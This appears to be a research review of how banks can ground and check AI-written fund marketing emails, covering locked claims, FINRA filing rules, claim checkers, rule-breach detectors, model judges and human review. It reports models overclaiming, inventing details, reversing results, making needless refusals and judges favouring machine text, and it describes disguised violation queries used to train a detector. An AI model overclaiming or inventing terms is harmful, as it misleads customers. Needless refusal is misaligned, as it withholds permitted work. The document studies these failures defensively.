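The models still copied the numbers into their sentences, which may explain some of the remaining errors. If 0.7% of figures were wrong, a campaign of 330,000 emails with one figure each would send about 2,300 customers a wrong figure.

But inserting the right number isn't always enough. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of writing up medical research results. In one, the model chose which findings and numbers to report, and software inserted them into a template. In another, called claim-locked reporting, software first fixed each claim, including its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text could state it. The model then wrote only the connecting prose.

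| Measure | Model fills a template | Locked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers each time, brain-scan reports | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Same numbers each time, clinical-trial reports | 79.5% | 100% |
| Trial reports that reversed the result | 14.3% | 0% |
| Overconfident sentences per brain-scan report | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The first two rows measure how much the numbers overlapped when the system wrote the same report again. The reversals matter more, because a system can be consistently wrong. People checked 120 trial reports per method, and the template reversed the result slightly more often than free text did (12.0%). Locked claims avoided reversals largely because software copied the direction of the result from the record.

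Fan and colleagues also show how a correct number can mislead. One analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 remained after accounting for body mass index. A template can report the first number accurately but omit the second.

The equivalent in the fund email is mentioning the cashback without its condition. The first check catches this omission, but the bank can prevent it with a locked claim, by making {{offer.cashback}} expand to the whole phrase "£100 cashback if you invest £5,000 or more and keep it invested for 12 months". The model then can't use the amount alone.

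### What can still go wrong

All four of these errors would pass the digit search:

| What the model does | What the customer sees | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "The platform fee is {{fund.total_charge}}" | The platform fee is 0.70% | Wrong placeholder: the platform fee is 0.25% |
| Writes "You are guaranteed {{offer.cashback}} cashback" | You are guaranteed £100 cashback | The cashback depends on a condition |
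| Writes "That would be {{calc.annual_charge}} a month" | That would be £86.80 a month | Wrong period: this would be £1,041.60 a year |
| Puts {{fund.warning}} below the unsubscribe link | The approved warning, at the very bottom | Few customers will read it |

The model could choose the wrong placeholder often enough to matter. If each placeholder were right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of emails with six placeholders would contain a mistake. Newer models choosing from six names should do better than GPT-4 did with a large table of basketball statistics. The bank can reduce the risk further by making each placeholder expand to a complete phrase, such as "a platform fee of 0.25% a year", which also supplies the time period.

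The bank still has to check the model's own words, because longer phrases don't prevent the model from writing "guaranteed" in front of them or giving unapproved advice. For example, "You should move your {{customer.balance}} today" gives such advice, even though it contains no digits and inserts the correct balance.

Software should control the warning's placement as well as its wording. FINRA allows information in a footnote only if putting it there wouldn't make the message harder for an investor to understand. If the layout always puts the warning directly after the cashback, in the same size of type, the model doesn't choose where it goes.

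### FINRA's filing exclusion for templates

Fixed wording can also reduce the number of messages a US broker must file with FINRA. The broker must normally file a retail communication that promotes a specific fund within 10 business days of first use. It does not have to file a message that follows a template it has already filed, if the only changes are updates to "statistical or other non-narrative information" or certain kinds of factual narrative.

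The exclusion originally covered only the statistical and non-narrative changes, according to the law firm Chapman's client alert on FINRA's proposal to expand it. It now also allows narrative that makes no predictions, provided the narrative describes market events during the period covered, describes factual changes in the fund's holdings, or comes from documents the fund has filed with the SEC.

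FINRA's FAQ gives the example of a firm that produces a separate fact sheet for each share class of its funds. The sheets for any one fund differ only in sales charges, fees and performance. Once the firm has filed the sheets for every class of one fund, it needs to file only one sheet for each of its other funds, as long as the sheets follow the same format.

A fund email in which only the charges change resembles this example, so it has a good chance of qualifying. An email that inserts each customer's balance is less certain to qualify, because FINRA's examples don't cover personal data. An email that a model rewrites for each customer probably wouldn't qualify, because a new opening or explanation of the benefits is narrative and isn't among the permitted changes.

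A separate exclusion covers reuse of a filed message without material change. FINRA's examples of immaterial changes include a new colour scheme, a layout for phones and a fund's new name. A reworded sentence might also be immaterial, but the broker would have to judge that for every version. Neither exclusion removes the requirement for a principal's approval.

### How much variety is worth keeping?

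Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that carefully built templates can guarantee against hallucination, but note that they take a lot of work to write and may sound robotic. A bank can restore some variety by approving interchangeable sentences. Five openings, four explanations of the fund and three closings make 60 different emails from 12 sentences. At a minute each, a reviewer could read all 60 in an hour and check for combinations that sound odd or mislead. Reading 330,000 individually written emails at the same speed would take 5,500 hours.

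The bank could no longer respond to details that nobody anticipated when writing the 12 sentences. For a fund offer, this is a small loss, because many of those details are guesses about the customer that should stay out of the message anyway. The sales gains in the bank experiments Nordqvist describes came from choosing how to present each offer, and a bank could probably do much of that with approved variants.

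For funds and loans, the bank should therefore lock every charge, condition and warning, and have the model choose among approved sentences. If the bank wants the model to write new text, the best places are the subject line and opening, because they are short enough to check and needn't mention any terms. Free wording makes more sense in messages that contain no terms, such as an invitation to a branch event.

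## How are drafts checked before they are sent?

Even when software inserts the figures and warnings, a bank has to check the words the model wrote. It makes sense to run the quick, exact checks first and use the slower, less certain ones only on the drafts that pass. The fund email would first be checked against word lists, then its claims would be compared with the product record, and then a model would look for rule breaches. Finally, people would review some or all of the drafts.

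### Word lists and required text

Text-matching rules handle the requirements that software can check exactly. A word list stops any draft that contains a banned phrase, such as "risk-free" or "guaranteed". A required-text rule stops any draft that lacks required wording, such as the approved warning. Some rules combine the two. For example, if a US loan message contains a dollar amount followed by "a month", the software looks for "annual percentage rate".

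*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar first step in MarketingFM, an Amazon system that writes search advertisements. Software first rejects ads containing words such as "sale", "discounts" or "clearance", which could mislead readers about the price. A language model then evaluates the rest. When people reviewed 150,000 of the system's ads, they rejected about 300 for mentioning sales. A short word list could probably have caught most of those.

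A search for banned words doesn't account for context, so it flags "Returns are not guaranteed" and misses "your money will only grow." The false alarms are manageable, because software can remove approved sentences before it searches the rest. Missed promises are a much harder problem, because there are endless ways to word a promise. The bank can add each new phrase to the list when a reviewer finds it, but some customers may already have read it.

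### Checking claims one at a time

It is hard to label a whole email true or false, because one wrong figure can sit among five right ones. Claim checking splits the text into single statements and compares each with the source. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built a system of this kind for answers about US company filings. After it has retrieved the relevant text and tables, it works in four steps:

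1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, and sorts them into six types.
2. Another model finds the passage or table cell that bears on each claim.
3. The system labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable", which means that the source contains nothing relevant. For a calculated figure, it picks a formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs and redoes the sum. It accepts a result within 0.5%, to allow for rounding.
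4. It rewrites the claims that failed and adds citations.

The "unverifiable" label matters for marketing, because a product record rarely contradicts an invented offer. It just doesn't mention it.

Suppose a model writes this draft for the fictional bank's saver, typing the figures itself:

> Our fund is open to UK savers and costs less than it did last year. The fund charge has been 0.45% a year since 1 January. With the platform fee of 0.25%, you would pay £68.80 a year on £12,400. Invest £5,000 or more and we will pay you £100 cashback. The FCA has approved the fund, and it's a smart home for your savings. The value of investments can fall, and you may get back less than you put in.

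If the method works as designed, it should produce these results:

| Claim | Type | Comparison | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund is open to UK savers | Entity and attribute | Matches the country and customer fields | Supported |
| It costs less than last year | Comparative | Last year's charge isn't in the supplied record | Unverifiable |
| The fund charge is 0.45% | Numerical | Matches the record | Supported |
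| That charge began on 1 January | Temporal | Matches the start date | Supported |
| The platform fee is 0.25% | Numerical | Matches the record | Supported |
| The charges on £12,400 are £68.80 a year | Computational | 12,400 × 0.70% = £86.80 | Contradicted |
| Investing £5,000 or more earns £100 | Numerical | Both amounts match | Supported |
| The FCA has approved the fund | Regulatory | The record doesn't mention approval | Unverifiable |

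The second claim is true, since the charge was 0.50% last year, but the checker can't confirm it because the date filter removed the expired record. The bank could add an approved comparison to the current record or omit the sentence.

Two faults go undetected. "A smart home for your savings" is an opinion, so there is nothing to compare it with. The cashback sentence omits the condition that the customer must keep the money invested for 12 months. A strict checker might detect that the record contains a second condition, but one that only compares the amounts would not.

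#### How well FinGround works

Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. Calculated figures were wrong most often, at 28.4%, and statements about regulation least often, at 8.3%. They measured the checker by its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of false claims that it flags). These are the two rates that the F1 score combines:

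F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker is a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o. Its precision was 92.7% and its recall 90.2%, for an F1 score of 91.4%. It costs about $0.003 per answer, so checking 330,000 emails would cost about $1,000.

It is weaker on small errors, such as a fund charge of 0.46% instead of 0.45%. On 50 claims whose figures were within 5% of the correct value, recall fell to 71.4%. The 0.5% tolerance would also let any figure from about £86.37 to £87.23 pass as the yearly charge. A bank has the exact values, so ordinary software should compare the draft's figures with them and accept no difference.

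To find out how much the checking itself helps, Guo and colleagues had to separate it from the search. A system with better retrieval makes fewer errors even if nobody checks its answers. They therefore gave the competing systems the same retrieved material as FinGround and compared the share of claims that were contradicted or unverifiable. On questions about earnings reports, the results were:

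| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Better retrieval lowered the rate of unsupported claims by 7.3 percentage points, and checking and rewriting lowered it by another 7.7. But the last step didn't increase the number of correct answers. The measure also favors FinGround, because it counts the same kinds of claims the system is designed to find and rewrite. Removing unsupported claims is still worthwhile for marketing, since the bank can leave out a sentence it can't support.

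FinGround's rewriting step is less suitable for a bank because 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims contained a new error. FinGround can also flag claims without rewriting them, which is safer for an email about charges.

All the tests used English-language US filings, so they don't show how the checker would perform on marketing messages. Guo and colleagues also warn that "supported" means consistent with the source, which may be wrong.

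### Detecting rule breaches

A claim checker compares a draft with facts, so it can't judge advice such as "you should move your £12,400 today". To catch a sentence like that, the bank needs a detector that compares the draft with rules. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Alibaba Cloud, trained such a detector for conversations with financial chatbots.

A large language model extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations from 3,120 public documents issued by Chinese financial regulators, and software grouped the similar ones. Three senior financial experts then resolved overlaps and added categories that the model had missed. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories, such as money laundering and consumer rights violations, divided into 35 subcategories.

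The team then generated training data from the taxonomy:

- A model wrote 13,980 questions from people seeking help with a violation.
- It disguised them in various ways, for example with technical jargon or by posing as a compliance officer, to produce another 41,940.
- For each of these questions, it wrote a harmless version with similar wording. "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements".
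- Several models answered the questions, including some whose safety training had been removed.
- A group of models labelled the answers by majority vote.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this data. A second round of training used self-play, in which the model wrote new questions and then tried to classify them. The reward was highest for questions it classified correctly about half the time, which kept them difficult but not impossible.

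For the test, three experts labelled a separate set of questions and answers. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels, changed 108 after discussion and discarded 30 pairs, leaving 1,020. They judged 744 of the questions and 315 of the answers to be in breach.

| Detector | F1 on questions | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, a general safety model, on its strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
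| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The last row is calculated from the numbers of breaches and is not one of the paper's results. Because nearly three quarters of the questions were in breach, a program that flagged every question would have beaten all the general models. The scores on answers are more informative, and answers are more like marketing messages. FinGuard beat the best general model by 21 points on answers, though GPT-5.1 is now an old model. FinGuard also had the advantage of training on questions and answers from the same process that produced the test.

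#### Would it work on marketing, or outside China?

"Misleading marketing" is one of FinGuard's 35 subcategories and accounts for at most 30 of the 1,020 pairs. The paper breaks down its scores by category only for questions, so it doesn't show how well the detector recognises a misleading answer about a product. Checking a fund email is also a different task from FinGuard's, which is to judge long chatbot answers, often to people who want help with wrongdoing. A fund email is short, answers no question and may break a rule with one phrase.

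The data is entirely in Chinese and based on Chinese rules. A UK bank would have to repeat the process with UK documents and experts, because a detector trained on other rules can't be relied on to flag sentences that count as personal recommendations under UK law.

Dou and colleagues tested whether FinGuard could adapt to ten policy documents from new sources. After further self-play based on those documents, its F1 score on 100 new questions rose from 68.4 to 93.6. But all 100 questions were in breach, so false alarms were impossible and flagging every question would have scored 100. The scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 of the questions before the extra training and 88 afterwards.

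#### A test on bank marketing

The test closest to the fund email comes from the US bank Capital One. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, started with 680 marketing emails and 460 requirements. One requirement is that an advertisement for an account with a temporary fee waiver must give the date when the fee begins.

Their system first ranks the requirements by how relevant they seem to an email and keeps the top 50. This step found 89% of the requirements that another language model judged relevant. A second model then compares the email with each requirement in turn.

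To test this second step, the researchers had a language model insert violations into emails while changing as little as possible, then remove them to create compliant versions. Half the test cases contained a violation. The best detector, a very small model with 3 billion parameters, caught 74% of the violations, and 64% of its flags were correct. Since 89% of requirements reach the detector, the whole system would catch about 66% of violations if the detector's 74% rate held.

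These figures also imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant cases. Emails in Purpura and colleagues' test data had about ten relevant requirements on average, so a fully compliant email might get about four false alarms. They intend the tool to support human reviewers, and with this many false alarms it couldn't replace them. A larger model would probably do much better.

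### Using a language model as a judge

Instead of training a special model, a bank can also have a general language model check drafts by giving it the bank's standards, the product record and a few examples of good and bad drafts. This is called using a model as a judge. MarketingFM provides the largest test of this method on marketing text.

MarketingFM starts from a phrase that shoppers search for, retrieves matching products and uses a version of Claude Haiku to write the advertisement. The model often exceeded the 30-character limit for headlines, so it wrote twice as many as needed and then shortened them in a second step.

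The first version retrieved products by similarity of meaning. For "Stanley Cup", it confused an ice hockey trophy with a fashionable brand of water bottle. People rejected 15% of its ads in a test of about 3,000 search phrases. The second version used the products that already appeared on Amazon's results page for each phrase. People reviewed 150,000 of its ads for 10,000 phrases and rejected 2.79%. Liu and colleagues also changed the writing instructions, so better retrieval may not explain the whole improvement.

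| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of all ads |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | 48.64% | 1.36% |
| Too specific | 22.49% | 0.63% |
| Overclaiming | 13.92% | 0.39% |
| Mentions sales | 7.11% | 0.20% |
| Bias (narrows the audience unnecessarily) | 5.96% | 0.17% |

The most important category for a bank is overclaiming, which Liu and colleagues define as exaggerating a product's benefits beyond what is reasonable or substantiated. FINRA has a similar ban on exaggerated and unwarranted claims. About 580 of the 150,000 ads overclaimed, even though the prompt included real product details.

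The study compares two methods of retrieval, and tests the generated ads online against ordinary templates. It doesn't include ads written without retrieval. In the larger online test, clicks rose by 8% on mobile phones and 9% on desktop computers. The paper's abstract calls the 9% a rise in the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click, but its results show that this rate didn't change significantly. Clicks rose because the search engine showed the new ads more often.

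#### How good was the judge?

The judge scored each ad from 0 to 5 for relevance and for generality, meaning that the ad wasn't too narrow for the search phrase. Together with the word rules, it agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of ads, but accepting every ad would have agreed with them on 97.21%. The results per 10,000 ads are as follows.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
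| Judge accepted | 8,831 | 153 |
| Judge rejected | 890 | 126 |

The judge passed 153 (55%) of the 279 ads that people had rejected. People had rejected only 12% of the 1,016 ads that the judge rejected. With a stricter threshold, the judge passed only 97 of the bad ads but rejected 3,527 good ones.

Giving the judge the product details made it reject fewer good ads. With only the search phrase and the ad, it rejected 35.42% of the ads that people had accepted. With the product details, this fell to 18.61%, while the number of bad ads it passed hardly changed. A judge for the fund email should likewise receive the product record and the relevant rules.

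Overclaiming had no score of its own in this version. Liu and colleagues later had a stronger model study where the judge and the reviewers disagreed and suggest better instructions. One suggestion was to add a score for exaggeration. The stronger model was much worse at choosing pass marks. On one test, the refined judge was right 52% of the time with the model's pass marks, compared with 67% to 71% with marks chosen by experts.

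A model judge may also score machine-written text too highly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model judges gave higher scores to machine-written research papers than to comparable human-written ones. In the 15 pairs where the judges most favoured the machine-written paper, human annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. Those pairs were the most likely to show disagreement, so the figures exaggerate the usual gap. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) also found that reviews written entirely by models were more favourable than human reviews, but not especially favourable to papers written with a model's help. A bank can check its own judge for either problem by giving it drafts with known faults.

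### Human review

Automatic checks reduce the number of drafts people have to read, but when breaches are rare, most of the flagged drafts can be compliant. Suppose 1% of a campaign's 100,000 drafts break a rule, and the detector catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant drafts. It would flag 5,850 drafts, of which 4,950 are compliant.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
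| In breach | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compliant | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

People now have 5,850 drafts to read instead of 100,000. At a minute each, that takes about 98 hours instead of 1,667. But only 900 of the flagged drafts, or 15%, are actual breaches, and the other 100 breaches are among the unflagged drafts, which nobody has read. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would reduce the flagged drafts to 1,890, nearly half of them actual breaches, but the detector would still miss the other 100.

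#### What reviewers miss

The table does not allow for reviewers missing breaches, but Amazon's audit of its human reviewers suggests that they do. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and found mistakes in 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections. Acceptances were so much more common that, at these error rates, the reviewers would have wrongly accepted about 2.9% of all ads and correctly rejected only about 2%, missing more bad ads than they caught. This estimate is rough, because a small change in the 3% would alter it considerably.

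People may also trust a draft too much because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether the person is accountable for the result.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 people on a task similar to checking a fund charge. Each person saw ten tables of company greenhouse gas emissions, with a figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors.

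| Error | How often people caught it | Equivalent in the fund email |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | £68.80 instead of £86.80 |
| Right figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Last year's fund charge |
| Figure that breaks the rules for the task | 31% | A misleading claim or unapproved advice |

Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help. Participants flagged fewer figures as wrong when they had to enter the correct value for each one they flagged. A bank should therefore let reviewers reject a draft without rewriting it.

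Every figure carried the AI label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful with a colleague's work. The participants were online workers who had just learned the rules, and a qualified compliance officer should do much better than 31% on the third kind of error. But software is also weakest on this kind, so the bank relies most on people for the errors that people find hardest. If reviewers recognised only 31% of the 900 breaches in the flagged pile, they would stop 279, and 721 of the original 1,000 would reach customers.

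When 85% of flags are false alarms, a reviewer may start to dismiss them, and a green tick on the screen may lead the reviewer to read less carefully. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can make people trust the machine more.

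A flag should show the reviewer what to compare, such as "£68.80 in draft, £86.80 in record". In a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 financial analysts rated this kind of explanation its most valuable feature. A reference to the exact table cell let them check a claim in seconds.

#### Sampling the drafts that passed

The bank has to read some unflagged drafts to estimate how many breaches the detector misses. In the example, 100 of the 94,150 unflagged drafts are in breach. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 35% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would need to read about 2,800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

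A clean sample therefore proves less than it seems to. If reviewers find no breaches in *n* randomly chosen drafts, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

3 / *n*

For 1,000 drafts, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow about 280 breaches among the drafts that passed. This assumes the reviewers notice every breach they read.

The bank can find more faults by selecting drafts for review, such as those the judge was least sure about or those from a new campaign, than by picking them at random. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's uncertain cases to improve its instructions, it passed a slightly smaller share of bad ads and rejected slightly fewer good ones. Using a varied set of ads instead led to a larger drop in the share of bad ads passed, but the judge then rejected twice as many good ones. A targeted sample can't show how common breaches are overall, so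 the bank needs a random one too.

If FINRA adopts its July proposal, a US broker could review a sample of messages instead of having a principal approve each one in advance, but only for categories that its own procedures exempt. The broker would have to train staff in those procedures, monitor compliance and keep evidence of both. FINRA also accepts generative AI tools as part of a firm's system for reviewing communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

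#### Keeping records

The bank should keep the logs of prompts, outputs and model versions that FINRA suggests, as well as the customer profile, the version of the product record, the result of each check, the reviewer's decision and the final text. If a customer complains about the £68.80, staff can then find out whether the model, the record or the calculation caused the error, and which other customers received it.

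The same records can reveal problems with the review itself. If someone approves 500 flagged drafts in a row at five seconds each, they probably aren't reading them. The bank can test this directly by adding drafts with known faults to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. It must make sure none of those drafts can be sent.

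## Does grounding reduce factual errors?

Grounding almost certainly makes a fund email more accurate, because a model has no reliable source for a bank's current charges unless the bank supplies them. The size of the improvement is harder to estimate, because no published experiment seems to have compared financial offers written with and without product records. The nearest direct evidence is Shanivendra's test of 400 generated messages, which counted citations instead of errors. Other studies did measure errors, but on related tasks such as answering questions about company accounts or the law.

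### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, one model would write the same offers twice, once with the product record in the prompt and once without it as the ungrounded baseline. If the two sets also differed in the model, the instructions or the length, any of these could explain a difference in errors.

A test of grounding has to count missing facts as well as false ones. Without the record, a model might invent "no fees in your first year", or it might write a vague email that mentions no terms. The vague email contains no factual errors, but it doesn't tell the customer what the fund costs. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They trained a model to keep to retrieved financial documents by rewarding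 correct statements. They added a second reward for including at least as many statements as the original model, so that the model couldn't score well by writing very little.

Human reviewers should check all the claims, or at least a large sample. The automatic checker built by Guo and colleagues missed more than a quarter of the false figures within 5% of the correct value. A test that relied on it would undercount the mistakes customers are least likely to notice.

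The test also has to separate serious errors from trivial ones. An email that gives the yearly charges on £12,400 as £86.08 instead of £86.80 is wrong by 72p. If an email wrongly promises everyone £100 cashback, a customer who invests £1,000 won't get the £100 they expected. Calling the fund "as safe as your savings account" could cost somebody thousands of pounds. The studies below mostly count errors without grading their severity.

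### Shanivendra's 400 messages

Shanivendra had a language model write offers of about 50 words from retrieved passages. The results for 400 requests were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The system produced a response | 100% |
| The output had a valid format | 99.2% |
| The message contained a citation | 98.5% |
| The citation matched the retrieved text | 96.5% |

Shanivendra scored the outputs after software had repaired them. Before the repairs, 4.2% had syntax errors, so the 99.2% rate of valid formatting reflects both the model and the repair program. A bank would probably make the same repairs, but they affect only the format. The paper also gives an overall error rate of 0.8% for "minor formatting or citation failures". That rate can't include every citation failure, because 1.5% of the messages had no citation. It is probably just the share of outputs whose format was still invalid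 after the repairs.

None of these measures tests whether a claim is true. A message that cited the right passage but gave the fund charge as 0.54% instead of 0.45% would probably pass every test in the table. It would also pass if it included a made-up fee waiver, since one good citation is enough for the whole message.

In the abstract, Shanivendra writes that citation-based retrieval "reduces unsupported generation". This is plausible, but the experiment can't show it. The model had retrieved passages for all 400 messages, so there is no rate of unsupported claims without retrieval to compare against. The paper compares several versions of the predictive model, which chooses the offer, but makes no equivalent comparison for the text.

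#### What 400 perfect messages would prove

If reviewers had checked every claim in the 400 messages and found no errors, they could be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, only that fewer than about 0.75% of messages contained errors. In a campaign of 330,000 messages, that could still mean nearly 2,500 with errors. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one message in 10,000 contains an error, they would have to check about 30,000 and find no errors. Even that result would apply only to similar messages, so they would have to test again for a new product or a new version of the model.

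### The same model with and without documents

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair comparison, though they test general knowledge instead of finance. They had a small model, Mistral 7B, answer questions from memory and then with retrieved passages. The questions came from HotPotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and Musique, a dataset in which each question requires combining two to four facts. Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones.

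| Questions | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | None | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotPotQA | Retrieved | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Musique | None | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Retrieved | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |

On HotPotQA, retrieval reduced wrong answers by 16 percentage points. On Musique, it reduced them by only 4 points, although correct answers rose by 22, more than on HotPotQA. Most of that rise was matched by a fall in the share of questions that the model declined to answer. For a bank that cares most about avoiding false statements, retrieval therefore worked better on HotPotQA.

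Larger models also declined to answer less often when they had passages. In one set of questions about recent events, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer. But a model should decline less often once it has the facts, and 77.4% of the questions about recent events came with enough information to answer them, so much of the change was an improvement.

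These results seem to conflict with DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test, where retrieval made models decline to answer more often. The difference probably lies in what the models did without documents. They tended to answer the Minecraft questions, and the passages exposed gaps in their knowledge. They already tended to decline questions about recent events, and the passages gave them material for an answer. Questions about a bank's charges could produce either result, depending on whether the model treats "the fund charge" as a private fact or as something it can estimate from other funds.

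#### Better and worse retrieval in finance

In the closest financial comparison, by Guo and colleagues, better search results cut GPT-4o's unsupported claims by more than a third. The same results reduced the rate of unsupported claims by similar proportions in Self-RAG (from 22.1% to 13.7%) and CRAG (from 23.8% to 14.9%), two systems designed to judge the passages they retrieve.

All these systems had documents in both conditions, so the experiment compares better grounding with weaker grounding, not with no grounding. It does show that search quality matters a great deal. When the researchers stopped their own system from retrieving tables, its error rate on questions about mixed text and tables rose from 3.8% to 10.6%, even though it was still checking its answers. A fund email drafted from a brochure that leaves out the fee table would have the same weakness.

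### Legal research tools

Some of the most careful evidence comes from a legal study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested three commercial research tools that answer questions from retrieved legal documents. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. A separate expert rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of them.

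An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper support. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
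| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less overall, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it often didn't answer. When it did answer, it was wrong almost half the time. Neither its direct answers nor Westlaw's were significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

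The study didn't compare the same model with and without retrieval. The companies don't disclose exactly how their tools work, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it guess more. The gap between 43% and 17% could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of retrieval alone.

LLRX reports similar evidence from a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students did legal tasks with different kinds of help. Students who used a retrieval tool made about as many hallucinated claims as those with no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Here too, the systems differed in more than retrieval. In a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy, about the same as the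 specialised tools.

#### Why the tools were wrong

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to find what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and a source that didn't apply to the question contributed to 38%. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, and several of its answers stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Another error was attributing to the court a statement that the judge was only quoting from the defendant.

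Ask Practical Law AI described a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title. A fund email could contain the same kind of error if the record contained "The £100 cashback offer ended on 30 November" and the model used only the words "£100 cashback".

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case marked as overturned. If so, some of the claims most likely to be false would have no citation. A bank would create the same problem if it filtered expired records out of its citations but not out of the prompt.

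LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That could mean only that every link leads to a real document, which could be true even if 17% of answers contain false claims. Shanivendra's 96.5% figure has the same limitation.

#### Longer answers contain more errors

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make a mistake. If errors were equally likely at every point in the text, an answer of *w* words with an error rate of *p* could be scaled to a 50-word message like this:

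rate for 50 words = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(50/*w*)

With the rates for direct answers, this calculation gives about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 8% for Westlaw, so length explains part of the difference between them. The calculation is crude, and both figures are too high for a fund email, which doesn't require the model to interpret a court's reasoning. But the calculation suggests that a short message may be considerably safer than a long answer from the same system.

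### Errors that remain when the right text is in the prompt

Legal sources are unusually hard to interpret. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, studied a setting closer to banking. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 questions using passages from Korean financial documents, and another model judged the answers. GPT-4o gave 14 answers (3.5%) that contradicted the sources, added unsupported details or missed the point of the question. Gemini gave 21 (5.2%). The judge separately counted needless refusals and answers to questions that the passages didn't cover.

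The researchers also analysed a field test of a financial chatbot already in use. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts examined 434 of these more closely and found that 224 were hallucinations.

| Type of error | Number | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | 73 | 33% |
| Answer to a question the sources didn't cover | 65 | 29% |
| Wrong number | 22 | 10% |
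| Answer that missed the question or one of its conditions | 21 | 9% |
| Misused financial term or altered wording | 12 | 5% |
| Contradiction of an earlier answer | 11 | 5% |
| Needless refusal | 11 | 5% |
| Unsupported opinion | 9 | 4% |

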